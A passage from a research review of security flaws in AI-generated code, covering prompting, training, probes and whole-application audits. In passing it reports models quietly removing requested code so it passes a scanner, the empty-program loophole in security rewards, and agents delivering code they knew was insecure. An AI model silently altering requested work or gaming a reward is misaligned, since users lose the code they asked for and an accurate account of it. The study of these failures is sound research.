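| Fixed passwords or keys (798) | Under 50% | Under 50% | Not given | Not given |
| Improper input validation (20) | Under 50% | Under 50% | Under 50% | 33% for o4-mini |
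| Missing rate limit (770) | Not given | Not given | Under 50% | Not given |

The wording of the general rules may explain some of these differences. The rules mention insecure deserialisation, which disappeared from four models' code, but not hard-coded passwords, which mostly stayed.

Some repairs created new weaknesses. When a prompt asked for validation, models often wrote a regular expression, a pattern that describes the allowed text. A careless pattern can let an attacker stall the server (CWE-1333). This Python line, for example, is meant to accept names made of letters and single spaces:

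```python
valid = re.fullmatch(r"([A-Za-z]+ ?)*", name)
```

If somebody enters 30 letters followed by an exclamation mark, Python tries all 2²⁹ (about 537 million) ways of dividing the letters into groups before rejecting the name. The pattern `[A-Za-z ]*` avoids this problem, though it also accepts double spaces.

DeepSeek's self-written prompt most often introduced log injection. The researchers think the model added logging to improve the code but didn't encode the logged values.

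The researchers also checked whether the programs still worked, using tests written by GPT-6 Sol. Many pass rates hardly changed, but some fell sharply. GPT-5's Python pass rate fell from 96% to 83% with the general rules, and DeepSeek's Go pass rate fell from 67% to 48% with a prompt it had written itself. Java pass rates were fairly stable, and GPT-4.1's rose from 93% to 96% with the general rules.

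### Why CWE-20 is so hard to remove

The researchers attribute the persistence of CWE-20 to how complex it is to validate input correctly. The way the scanner detects it may also be a cause. The CodeQL alert for external functions, which produced these findings in JavaScript and Java, can be triggered even by a parameterized query. A model that repairs SQL injection correctly may therefore keep the CWE-20 finding or gain one.

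This would also explain why four of the five models introduced CWE-20 more often than any other weakness. If a model passes the input to an outside validation library, that call may trigger the alert too. Prompts also reduced the number of flawed answers least in Java and JavaScript, where CWE-20 is most common. Self-written prompts reduced the number by 19% in Java and 75% in Python.

Some of the remaining findings are surely real, but a high CWE-20 count after a reminder is poor evidence that models can't validate input.

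### General reminders and named weaknesses

*Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) found that general security reminders did little. The study gave 424 Python tasks that invite insecure code to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. One prompt asked for secure code, another also mentioned standards such as OWASP's, and a third warned of malicious users. None consistently reduced the share of programs with a weakness. For GPT-4o, stronger prompts lowered the share of high-severity findings from 20.8% to 13.6%, but the low-severity share rose from 32% to 43.5%.

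Some tasks explicitly ask for an unsafe construct, so a model that follows the instructions will produce code that a scanner flags. The stricter prompts sometimes made models remove the construct without telling the user. The resulting code passes the scan but may not give users what they asked for.

Naming the weakness seems to work better than a general security reminder. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments in which telling the model to act as a security-conscious programmer reduced vulnerabilities by up to 56%, while prompts built around specific CWE types reduced them by up to 77% in one study and by 94.5% in another. These numbers come from different models and tasks, and most are best cases. The prompt that achieved the 94.5% reduction combined advice on the CWE type with universal rules and rules for the programming language, so the result can't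 be attributed to naming the weakness alone.

*SecureForge* (2026) compares the approaches more directly, using a plain request, a general security prompt and a prompt that adds information about the CWE type being tested. Its automatically optimised prompts reduced weaknesses more than any of these, including the one with CWE information.

Even concrete advice can fail. In a small follow-up to the fine-tuning study, the prompts named library functions to use, such as `secure_filename` for uploaded files. Severity fell by 70% to 73% in Python, but in Java the results ranged from a 37% fall to a 12% rise. Self-written prompts generally did better on the same programs.

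A programmer who can name the weakness in advance may not need the reminder. But naming it in the prompt is a useful way to test why models write vulnerable code. "CWE-89" tells a model almost nothing about SQL that it hasn't already learned, so if the name helps, the model is probably using knowledge it already had.

### When a reminder breaks the program

A security reminder can also make code less likely to work. Wendlinger and colleagues put a comment emphasising security before the code that small models had to complete. On CWEval, the comment raised the share of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's working programs that were secure from 40% to 52%. But the share of all its programs that worked fell from 42% to 33%, so the share that both worked and were secure stayed at 17%.

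StarCoder2, another small model, did far worse on a second benchmark. Its share of working programs fell from 73% to 20% because it often wrote more comments and no code. Its security rate rose to 82% because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so measuring security alone would have made the change look like an improvement.

### Reasoning before writing

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer. Averaged over the four languages in the fine-tuning study, the three reasoning models had weaknesses in 64% to 69% of their unaided answers, compared with 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 77% for GPT-4.1. Reasoning may have helped a little, although these models also differ in other ways.

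The gap is larger in Veracode's October 2025 results. GPT-5 passed 70% of the tasks, while GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason, passed 52%. Veracode suggests that reasoning acts like an internal code review. But o4-mini scored 59% at both its normal setting and its high setting, which allows more reasoning. GPT-5's higher score therefore seems to depend on what OpenAI taught the GPT-5 models to reason about, not just on how long they reason.

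Veracode found that newer models had improved only at avoiding SQL injection. This is true on average, but SQL injection alone can't explain GPT-5's 18-point lead over GPT-5-chat, which is about 14 of the 80 tasks. If GPT-5-chat did as well as the average model on SQL injection and cryptography, it failed only about seven of those 40 tasks, so at least half of GPT-5's lead must come from cross-site scripting and log injection.

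### Self-review and repair

Blain and Noiseux found that models often recognise flaws in code they have just written, but recognising a flaw doesn't guarantee that they can fix it. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code* cites work by Yan and colleagues in which asking models to find and fix their own flaws improved security by up to 28%, and having them list likely vulnerabilities before writing code improved it by up to 17%. When Fu and colleagues gave Copilot Chat a scanner's warnings, it fixed up to 55.5% of the weaknesses.

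*SecReason* describes software that checks draft code while the model is still reasoning. When a rule detects a flaw, the software interrupts the model, inserts a warning into its reasoning and lets it continue. On tasks where the model would otherwise introduce vulnerabilities, the warnings raised the share of runs that produced secure, working code from under 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%.

The models normally fail these tasks, so the gain across all tasks would be smaller, and the method can catch only flaws that its rules cover. But the result is good evidence that models can repair many flaws once something points them out, even though they often fail to detect those flaws at the right time on their own.

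### Training with security rewards

Security training needs a reward that a model can't earn by avoiding the task. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) points out that an empty program would always be "safe". Because writing tests for every task takes a lot of work, its method compares each new program with the one the model wrote before security training. A secure program earns a high reward only if it keeps the structure of the original, and very short or empty programs lose points.

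A scanner also measures security imperfectly. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) compares six security rewards for training two small Qwen models, combining each reward with one for passing functional tests. Adding a reward based on running the code made the other security rewards more effective. Averaging a static analyser's score with a model's security score did not help in the same way. With that averaged reward, 38% of the smaller model's programs and 57% of the larger model's both worked and were secure.

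Fine-tuning a model on security examples can badly damage its ability to program. Wendlinger and colleagues tested SafeCoder, an earlier method of this kind. On the CWEval benchmark, it cut the share of CodeLlama's programs that worked from 40% to 9%, and the share that were both working and secure from 19% to 5%. Mistral also did worse on CWEval after SafeCoder training, but on another benchmark it wrote slightly more programs that were both working and secure. Wendlinger and colleagues were promoting a competing method, though they reported SafeCoder's gain as well as its losses.

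Researchers can also edit a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) uses training to find a direction in the weights that separates secure from insecure behaviour, then shifts the model along it. Across six models, secure and working output rose by 28.3% on average, ranging from 3.2% to 60%. The researchers tested only 17 scenarios and chose the strength of the shift that did best on them, so the gain on new tasks could be lower.

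None of these experiments clearly breaks down its results by weakness type. They show that security training can change how a model writes code, but not which coding patterns change most easily.

### What models represent while writing

Researchers can look for security knowledge inside a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) tested models on equal amounts of secure and vulnerable code. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B was right 40% of the time when asked whether code was vulnerable, while a probe of the same model was right 82% of the time.

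About 27% of the model's answers were unusable, which lowered its accuracy to 40%, below chance. Among the rest, it was right about 55% of the time. The comparison also favored the probe, which had trained on 50 to 150 examples of each weakness, while the prompt contained four. Even so, the model's internal numbers evidently contain information about security that doesn't appear in its answers. The probe did better on SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting than on some memory errors, but each type seems to have had only about ten test examples.

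In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) found that a typo in a prompt can remove a security check from the generated code. They asked DeepSeek-Coder 33B for a function that unpacks an archive, and its code rejected files that would land outside the chosen folder. When they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the request, the check disappeared. The typo can't have removed the model's ability to guard against path traversal, so it must have changed whether the model used that ability.

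They then trained probes to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its code would work and be secure. They measured accuracy as the chance that a probe ranks a successful case above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes averaged 0.753 for flaws in handling input, such as SQL injection and path traversal, and 0.674 for unsafe settings, such as weak encryption keys and predictable salts.

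Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model decides early whether to include a validation check, because the check affects the structure of the whole function. It may choose a hash function or key size only when it reaches that word. The difference in scores between these two groups of weaknesses is statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the researchers sorted the weaknesses by hand, and the result is less convincing if they did so after seeing the scores. The probes also predict security together with whether the code works, so part of the difference may be unrelated to security.

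Changing a model's internal numbers has smaller effects than one might expect from the probes. When Wendlinger and colleagues added their security direction, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. They also found a direction for working code, which in the general-purpose Llama models was almost unrelated to the security direction, with a similarity of 0.02 to 0.09, where 1 would mean identical. In models specialised in code, the similarity ranged from 0.19 to 0.44. Training a model to write working code might therefore do little for security, as one would expect if the weaknesses come from training for function alone.

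### Which weaknesses respond

The table sorts the main types by how well they respond to these interventions.

| Weakness | Response | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, unsafe deserialisation | Strong | The model knows the secure form but doesn't always use it |
| Weak cryptography, command injection | Good but uneven | Mostly habit |
| Path traversal | Limited with prompts, better with fine-tuning | Habit, plus missing rules about permitted files |
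| Fixed passwords and keys | Weak with prompts | Habits from example code, plus no stated place to keep the secret |
| Improper input validation, missing rate limits | Weak | Missing information about the application, and for CWE-20 an alert that safe code can trigger |
| Cross-site scripting, log injection | Unclear | Habit, though difficulty tracing data may contribute |

SQL injection is the clearest case. Even an insecure example was enough to stop four models from writing code with this flaw. This fits the idea that models repeat patterns from their training data, but it also fits the idea that they are trained only to write code that works, since a reminder would help in either case.

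There is less evidence about weak cryptography. With the insecure example, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini stopped using broken or risky algorithms (CWE-327), which suggests that both could already produce safer ones. To set a rate limit, a model would have to guess how many requests an ordinary user makes, because the prompt doesn't give that number.

The most important gaps in the evidence concern cross-site scripting and log injection, because models so often fail to prevent them in Veracode's tests. The fine-tuning study doesn't report how much its remedies reduced either weakness in percentage terms, and all five models introduced some new cross-site scripting vulnerabilities. GPT-5's results suggest that models can learn to encode output, but nobody has shown that a reminder is enough to get them to do so.

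## Access-control and business-logic errors in whole applications

Most of the experiments with reminders and retraining used single functions or short programs. A whole application also has users with different permissions, and rules about what each may do. In tests of whole applications, missing permission checks often outrank injection. Some generated shop applications also accept orders for a negative number of items.

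### Two boards and one wrong question

Suppose a forum has many boards, each with its own managers. Ben manages board X, which is about chess, but not board Y, which is about cookery. A model might write this code for renaming a board:

```python
@app.post("/boards/<int:board_id>/title")
@login_required
def rename_board(board_id):
    if not current_user.manages_any_board():
        abort(403)
    board = db.get_or_404(Board, board_id)
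    board.title = request.form["title"]
    db.session.commit()
    return redirect(f"/boards/{board_id}")
```

The second line rejects anyone who hasn't logged in, and the `if` statement rejects ordinary members. Ben passes both checks because he manages the chess board. If he sends the request with the cookery board's number in the address, the program renames that board too. As with the altered invoice number, input validation and output encoding don't prevent this.

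The repair loads the board first and then asks about that particular board:

```python
    board = db.get_or_404(Board, board_id)
    if current_user not in board.managers:
        abort(403)
```

Whether the first version is a mistake depends on the forum. If its managers share responsibility for all the boards, the original code is correct, and the repair would stop Ben from doing his job. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) expresses this kind of rule as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which is true if user *u* may act on resource *r*. In a forum where the code is faulty, permitted(Ben, X) is true and permitted(Ben, Y) is false, but the code checks only that Ben may manage some board. SQL injection is simpler, because no application should let visitors rewrite its queries.

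Whether something is a business-logic error also depends on the application. *VibeContract* (2026) describes an account class that GPT-5.2 Instant wrote when asked to "Build an ATM Java project for me". The class accepts a negative opening balance. This is probably a mistake, but a bank moving overdrawn accounts from an older system would need that behavior.

Even an application's maintainers can get its access rules wrong. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) found defects in several official patches. One blocked the reported attack but could lock out the rightful owner. In another case, a patch by the model Kimi K2.7-Code followed the intended rules and avoided a defect in the official patch.

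### Why counts miss these errors

Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published access-control vulnerabilities from 25 open-source applications and ran CodeQL and Semgrep on the vulnerable versions. Neither tool found any of the 30, although Semgrep alone reported 6,398 findings. Both tools' authorization rules check for the guard that a framework normally provides. Ben's forum has such a guard, `@login_required`, and it works, but the next check uses the wrong board.

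An AI agent that audited the same applications without a fixed procedure found three of the 30. The researchers' system, which uses the same model, found 19. It lists every address at which an application accepts requests and examines the addresses one at a time. For each address, it infers from the surrounding code what the program should guarantee, then tries to construct a request that would break that guarantee. The system also produced about 77 reports per application, and a human reviewer confirmed only 42% of a sample of them.

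A scanner can also fail to notice that a security check protects the wrong pages. Pattern-based tools don't trace whether a program has attached its checks to the pages that need them, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*. The article reports a study by DryRun, which sells a tool that it says does better.

A more basic problem with tests of short functions is that they lack the context needed to judge access control. For example, a function that looks up a user by ID has no roles, owners or stated policy, so nobody can judge whether the person calling it should see the result. Veracode's four types of weakness don't include access-control errors, so its pass rates don't measure how often models make them.

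The way the CWE list divides weaknesses also affects the counts. Duarte and colleagues found that the advisories they studied mostly used two numbers, CWE-639 for records that a user can reach by changing an identifier and CWE-862 for missing authorization. Injection has separate numbers for databases, shells, web pages, logs and spreadsheets. Access control will therefore look small in a study that counts how many types fall into each category, but larger in one that ranks single types by their number of cases, because its cases fall under fewer numbers.

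In *Business Logic Errors*, MITRE gives these errors their own number, CWE-840, but prohibits assigning it to real vulnerabilities. MITRE explains that they are hard to find automatically because they usually involve "legitimate use of the application's functionality". For example, a user might submit an order for minus three books through the ordinary order form.

CVE records leave out many of the applications in which such errors occur. They mainly cover software that people distribute, and a clinic's booking site or a small online shop seldom gets one. CVE-2025-48757 is an exception. It concerns sites built with Lovable, a service that generates applications from descriptions. The sites' databases had inadequate rules about who could read which rows. That single record covers a flaw in many sites, so a count of CVE numbers understates the problem even here. All the vulnerabilities in Wang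 and colleagues' study have CVE numbers, and the Georgia Tech tracker also starts from public vulnerability databases.

### Xint's 28 applications

In July 2026 Xint, a security-testing service from the company Theori, published *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*. Xint scanned 27 small applications and one large one. For the small ones, three Anthropic models built a web-address shortener from a careful specification, and five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built a message board from a casual request for "a simple board". The large one was Gnuboard7, a content management system that AI had rebuilt from older code in an attempt to make it more secure.

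Xint expected many injection flaws, reasoning that models learn from so much code that contains them. It also expected many access-control errors. Instead, missing limits on resource use were the most common flaw, as in pages that return any number of results or logins that allow unlimited attempts. Xint's chart omits a few small numbers, but they can be calculated from the totals.

| Class of finding | 27 small applications | Gnuboard7 | Total |
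|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 71 | 22 | 93 |
| Authorization | 22 | 66 | 88 |
| Access boundaries, path traversal, request forgery | 10 | 44 | 54 |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 25 | 18 | 43 |
| Cross-site scripting and other output injection | 3 | 32 | 35 |
| Requests that interfere with each other | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Input handling and miscellaneous | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Weak credentials and secrets | 18 | 0 | 18 |
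| Authentication failures | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Command and code injection | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Other | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| All findings | 196 | 238 | 434 |

The small applications had three injection cases between them, while Gnuboard7 had 41, or 17% of its findings. Xint's conclusion that injection "barely showed up" is therefore true of the small applications but not of Gnuboard7.

Many of the resource findings may be less serious than their high severity scores suggest, because an attacker often has to fill the application with data before the attack works. Xint advises treating the number of high-severity cases as an upper limit. Among the 23 critical findings in the small applications, 11 were exposed secrets and only three were resource exhaustion.

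Authorization made up 11% of findings in the small applications (22 of 196) and 28% in Gnuboard7 (66 of 238). Xint gives the two-boards mistake as an example of what goes wrong in larger programs. It hypothesizes that a model can easily check who owns a post in a small application, but misses some of the hundreds of addresses where a large one has to apply the same rule.

Part of the difference comes from how Xint calculated the shares. Resource exhaustion was so common in the small applications that it lowered every other share. Excluding it narrows the gap, with authorization accounting for 18% of findings in the small applications and 31% in Gnuboard7. Besides being larger, Gnuboard7 is a different type of program from the others, and AI rebuilt it from existing code. With only one large application, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered.

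Xint is also inconsistent about how it confirmed its findings. It describes working through reproduction steps to "prove exploitability" for all 434, and SecurityWeek called them exploitable. But in its caveats, Xint writes that the findings are "not exploit-proven" and that nobody ran them as live attacks. It also says that checking removed about 4% of findings in both groups, but its totals fall by 15% overall, from 513 to 434, and by 25% in the small applications, from 260 to 196.

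Xint sells the scanner it used in the study and recommends it in the conclusion. The study included no human-written applications for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have made fewer of these mistakes.

### Regrouping the same findings

Xint's ranking splits input validation and encoding errors across four classes. The two injection classes (35 and 9 findings), input handling (22) and the class with traversal and request forgery (54) total 120 of the 434 findings, or 28%. Combined into one category, they would rank first.

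A grouping closer to OWASP's would move the 54 to access control and give a different winner:

| Grouping | Injection, validation and encoding | Access control | Resource exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xint's own classes | 44 | 88 | 93 |
| By missing defence | 120 | 88 | 93 |
| Closer to OWASP's | 66 | 142 | 93 |

The total of 120 is generous. In the small applications, the 10 findings in the traversal class are redirects and clickjacking, where an attacker's page tricks people into clicking on a hidden copy of the real site. Clickjacking has nothing to do with checking input. The 22 findings in the input-handling class also include miscellaneous ones. Leaving out all 32 reduces the total to 88, which is behind resource exhaustion and level with authorization.

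However, some of the resource findings, such as pages that don't limit how many results a visitor can request, could count as missing validation. Xint doesn't report how many of the 93 are of this kind.

The regrouped total also depends heavily on Gnuboard7, which supplied 97 of the 120. In the small applications, validation and encoding would make up only 12% of the findings, compared with 36% for resource exhaustion.

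### Five coding agents and three applications

In December 2025 the security startup Tenzai gave five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Replit and Devin) identical requests for three applications. A post about the test on xhack-net, a personal blog, lists the applications as a shop, a forum and a file server.

According to AppSec Day Israel's (2026) summary of the testers' talk, the requests specified functions and technology but included no security advice. The testers searched the 15 programs with three static analysis tools and two AI agents, one of them Tenzai's own product, and a person verified every finding. The summary reports 70 vulnerabilities, while SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69.

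None of the programs had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting vulnerability. The agents consistently used parameterized queries. They often failed to sanitize text for web pages, but the frameworks they chose encoded it automatically. A count of exploitable vulnerabilities excludes such omissions, but a scanner that checks each function separately might report them.

The agents did much worse where no standard fix exists. Tenzai asked for link previews as a trap, and all five agents introduced server-side request forgery. When Tenzai didn't specify that orders must be positive, four of the five agents' applications accepted negative quantities, and three allowed products with negative prices. Like the negative quantity in MITRE's example, these could count as missing validation or as business-logic errors.

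The agents made authorization errors even though the requests gave clear and detailed guidance on permissions. They handled basic rules fairly well but struggled as the rules became more complex. xhack-net describes two of the errors. Codex's shop checked who owned an order only if the user had the "shopper" role, so people with other roles could read anyone's orders. Claude Code's shop checked who owned a product before deleting it, but only if the user had logged in.

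Lines like these would produce the two mistakes:

```javascript
if (user.role === "shopper" && order.userId !== user.id) return res.sendStatus(403);
if (req.user && product.sellerId !== req.user.id) return res.sendStatus(403);
```

Each line refuses one kind of forbidden request and lets everything else through. If nobody has logged in, `req.user` is empty, the second condition is false and the deletion goes ahead. The safer form refuses everybody except the person with permission:

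```javascript
if (!req.user || product.sellerId !== req.user.id) return res.sendStatus(403);
```

The testers were most worried about protections that the agents never tried to write. According to xhack-net, none of the 15 applications had working protection against cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend. Only one limited login attempts, and the testers got around the limit by forging the header that reports a visitor's network address.

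The agents' totals were similar, ranging from 13 vulnerabilities each for Cursor, Codex and Replit to 16 for Claude Code. In *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, Holmes and McLaughlin quote Ori David, one of the researchers, as saying "we don't really have a winner". Tenzai sells AI security testing, so it benefits from the conclusion that people should test AI-written applications. But it also reported finding no exploitable SQL injection, which is less helpful to its business.

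### Two hundred deployed applications

For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) searched GitHub for projects begun by Claude Code or Lovable in which AI had made at least 90% of the changes and written at least 90% of the lines. They then studied 200 applications chosen at random from the 984 web applications with a working public address.

Two AI agents audited each application twice, with different security instructions each time. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent traced the path of the data and tried a harmless attack, which left 1,287 candidates. Two of the researchers then reviewed each candidate and kept only those that both judged exploitable.

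Of the 200 applications, 182 had vulnerabilities, for a total of 1,186. Access-control flaws were the most common with 339 (28.6%), followed by injection with 199 (16.8%) and authentication with 176 (14.8%). About 64% of the applications had an access-control flaw and 54% had an injection flaw.

Injection was much more common in the deployed applications than in Tenzai's test or Xint's small applications. A combination of factors could explain the difference. The deployed applications may include work by older models, and they are real projects with a median of about 8,000 lines. The researchers also used OWASP's injection category, which includes improper input validation, but the study doesn't break that category down.

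The order is somewhat uncertain because the same categories count path traversal and server-side request forgery as access control. If more than 70 of the 339 were of those two types, moving them to validation and encoding would make that group larger than access control. The researchers describe the access-control category as missing or incomplete authorization checks, which suggests that most of the 339 do concern permissions.

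The applications in their sample range from under 5,000 lines to over 20,000, so they could be used to test Xint's idea about size. Larger applications had more vulnerabilities, averaging 12.4 compared with 2.1 for the smallest, but fewer per line. However, the paper doesn't report whether the share involving access control also grew with size.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) reports a different ranking, based on 400 applications. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 specified applications twice, once with an added paragraph of security requirements and once without. Ordinary scanners then reported 6,721 findings. Security misconfiguration accounted for 37% of these and outdated components for 22%.

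This ranking results largely from the scanning method. Some of the scanners check an application's libraries against databases of known vulnerabilities, and others look for missing security headers. None of them, as used here, logs in as two different users to check whether one can read the other's messages.

Adding the security paragraph to the prompt reduced findings by about a third, mostly findings about settings such as headers and cookies. The paragraph also included an instruction to let users act only on their own resources, but these scanners couldn't measure whether that worked. Some agents took the paragraph as a request for more features. In 38 pairs of applications whose descriptions mention no users or roles, 36 of the applications built with the paragraph included a login or session library, compared with 17 of those built without it. Applications built with the paragraph used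 about twice as many libraries, so scanners reported more high-severity warnings about libraries, but high-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

### How the deployed flaws got there

Deng and colleagues also read the history of each vulnerable piece of code, including the agent's comments, and sorted the 1,186 vulnerabilities by how they arose.

| How the flaw arose | Example | Vulnerabilities |
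|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentioned a necessary protection | A page displays an outside response without encoding it | 658 |
| The design suited a demonstration | The program "encrypts" login tokens with Base64, which anyone can reverse | 174 |
| A protection didn't reach all the code | A new key check covers new addresses but not 11 older ones | 110 |
| A bug fix weakened security | A login with fixed credentials gets around an error | 100 |
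| The agent left a step to the user | The user publishes database backups on GitHub | 72 |
| A temporary gap became permanent | A comment reminds someone to add the password check, and nobody does | 50 |
| The instructions were insecure | Project notes ask for a Caesar cipher to protect a key | 9 |
| The agent invented something | The program calls an encryption function that doesn't exist | 13 |

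The largest group is defined by what was missing, which doesn't explain why the agent left it out. A model might omit a permission check because most example code has none, because nobody told it the rule, or because the application works without one.

The researchers recreated the situations in which 70 of the vulnerabilities had appeared and gave the same tasks to new agents. With a short, non-expert request, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production reduced this to 11.0%. When the original flaw was a missing protection that the request had not mentioned, the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. The added phrase doesn't specify the missing protection, so the agents must have been able to work out many of these protections without help.

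More detailed technical instructions instead raised the overall rate to 45.7%. The researchers think the agents followed the specification more literally and used less of their own judgement. In about a fifth of all runs where a flaw came back, the agent had recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix.

### From the type of weakness to its cause

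Wang and colleagues cite access control's 9.6% share as evidence that AI's flaws come from recognising patterns and not from errors in complex logic. The share might instead be low because CVE records miss many private applications. Programmers may also have written most of the permission checks themselves, in which case AI would have produced few of the faulty ones.

Even an accurate share wouldn't reveal the cause, because pattern recall can produce access-control errors too. Many tutorials show how to load a record by its number and display it, and most don't need to check who owns it. A model that repeats this pattern in an online shop's code will let customers read each other's orders. This is an access-control error, but the model makes it the same way it would make an SQL injection error by pasting a name into a query.

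*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) shows that omissions can recur as regularly as insecure lines of code. Missing rate limits were among the typical findings for features as different as submitting a payment, liking a post and viewing a shopping cart. The typical findings for viewing an order or an inbox include no permission errors, but the study may have missed them. Its findings have the names of CodeQL rules, and CodeQL found none of the 30 access-control errors in Duarte and colleagues' test.

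The relation between types and causes can be written as a sum over the categories of weakness:

share of flaws due to recall = sum of (category's share × fraction of that category due to recall)

If recall caused 80% of the flaws in every category, it would cause 80% of all flaws, whether access control made up 9.6% or 60% of them. Wang and colleagues estimated each category's share of all flaws, but not the fraction of each category's flaws that recall caused.

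Project histories offer better evidence about those fractions. In Deng and colleagues' study, 260 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities (22%) arose because a protection didn't reach all the code, a bug fix weakened security or a temporary gap became permanent. Recall alone can't easily explain these vulnerabilities, since they depend on what happened earlier in the project. All three causes often led to access-control errors. Tenzai's agents also got complex permissions wrong even after detailed guidance, so a lack of information can't fully explain their mistakes. Logic errors are therefore part of the problem in whole applications, even if they are rare in CVE records.

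Wang and colleagues' claim is easier to defend if limited to the failures they found most concentrated in AI code. Exporting a spreadsheet safely or hashing a password properly requires little knowledge of an application's rules, so a model that does either insecurely is more likely to have used a familiar pattern in the wrong place than to have misunderstood users' permissions. The experiments in which models wrote safer code after training on cleaner examples, or copied flaws from neighbouring files, show that models do reuse familiar patterns in this way.

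Their ranking by AI share is also partly protected against undercounting. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 400 access-control errors, or 25%. If CVE records include only half of the AI errors and half of the human ones, AI's share is 50 of 200, which is still 25%. Undercounting lowers the share only if a larger fraction of AI errors than of human errors is missing from the records. That may well be the case, because many agent-built applications are private websites. The 9.6% is less protected because it compares categories with each other.

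All five agents in Tenzai's test made some of the same mistakes, which also supports the claim, since a shared habit would have this effect. All five wrote code that fetched any address a user supplied, and none produced an application with working protection against cross-site request forgery. The two authorization errors that xhack-net describes differ from each other, as one might expect from separate slips in reasoning. But two errors are very few, and the agents may have made the same mistakes because they all received the same request with the same rules left out. A list of all the vulnerabilities with the lines responsible would show whether the agents' authorization errors repeat as often as their other mistakes.
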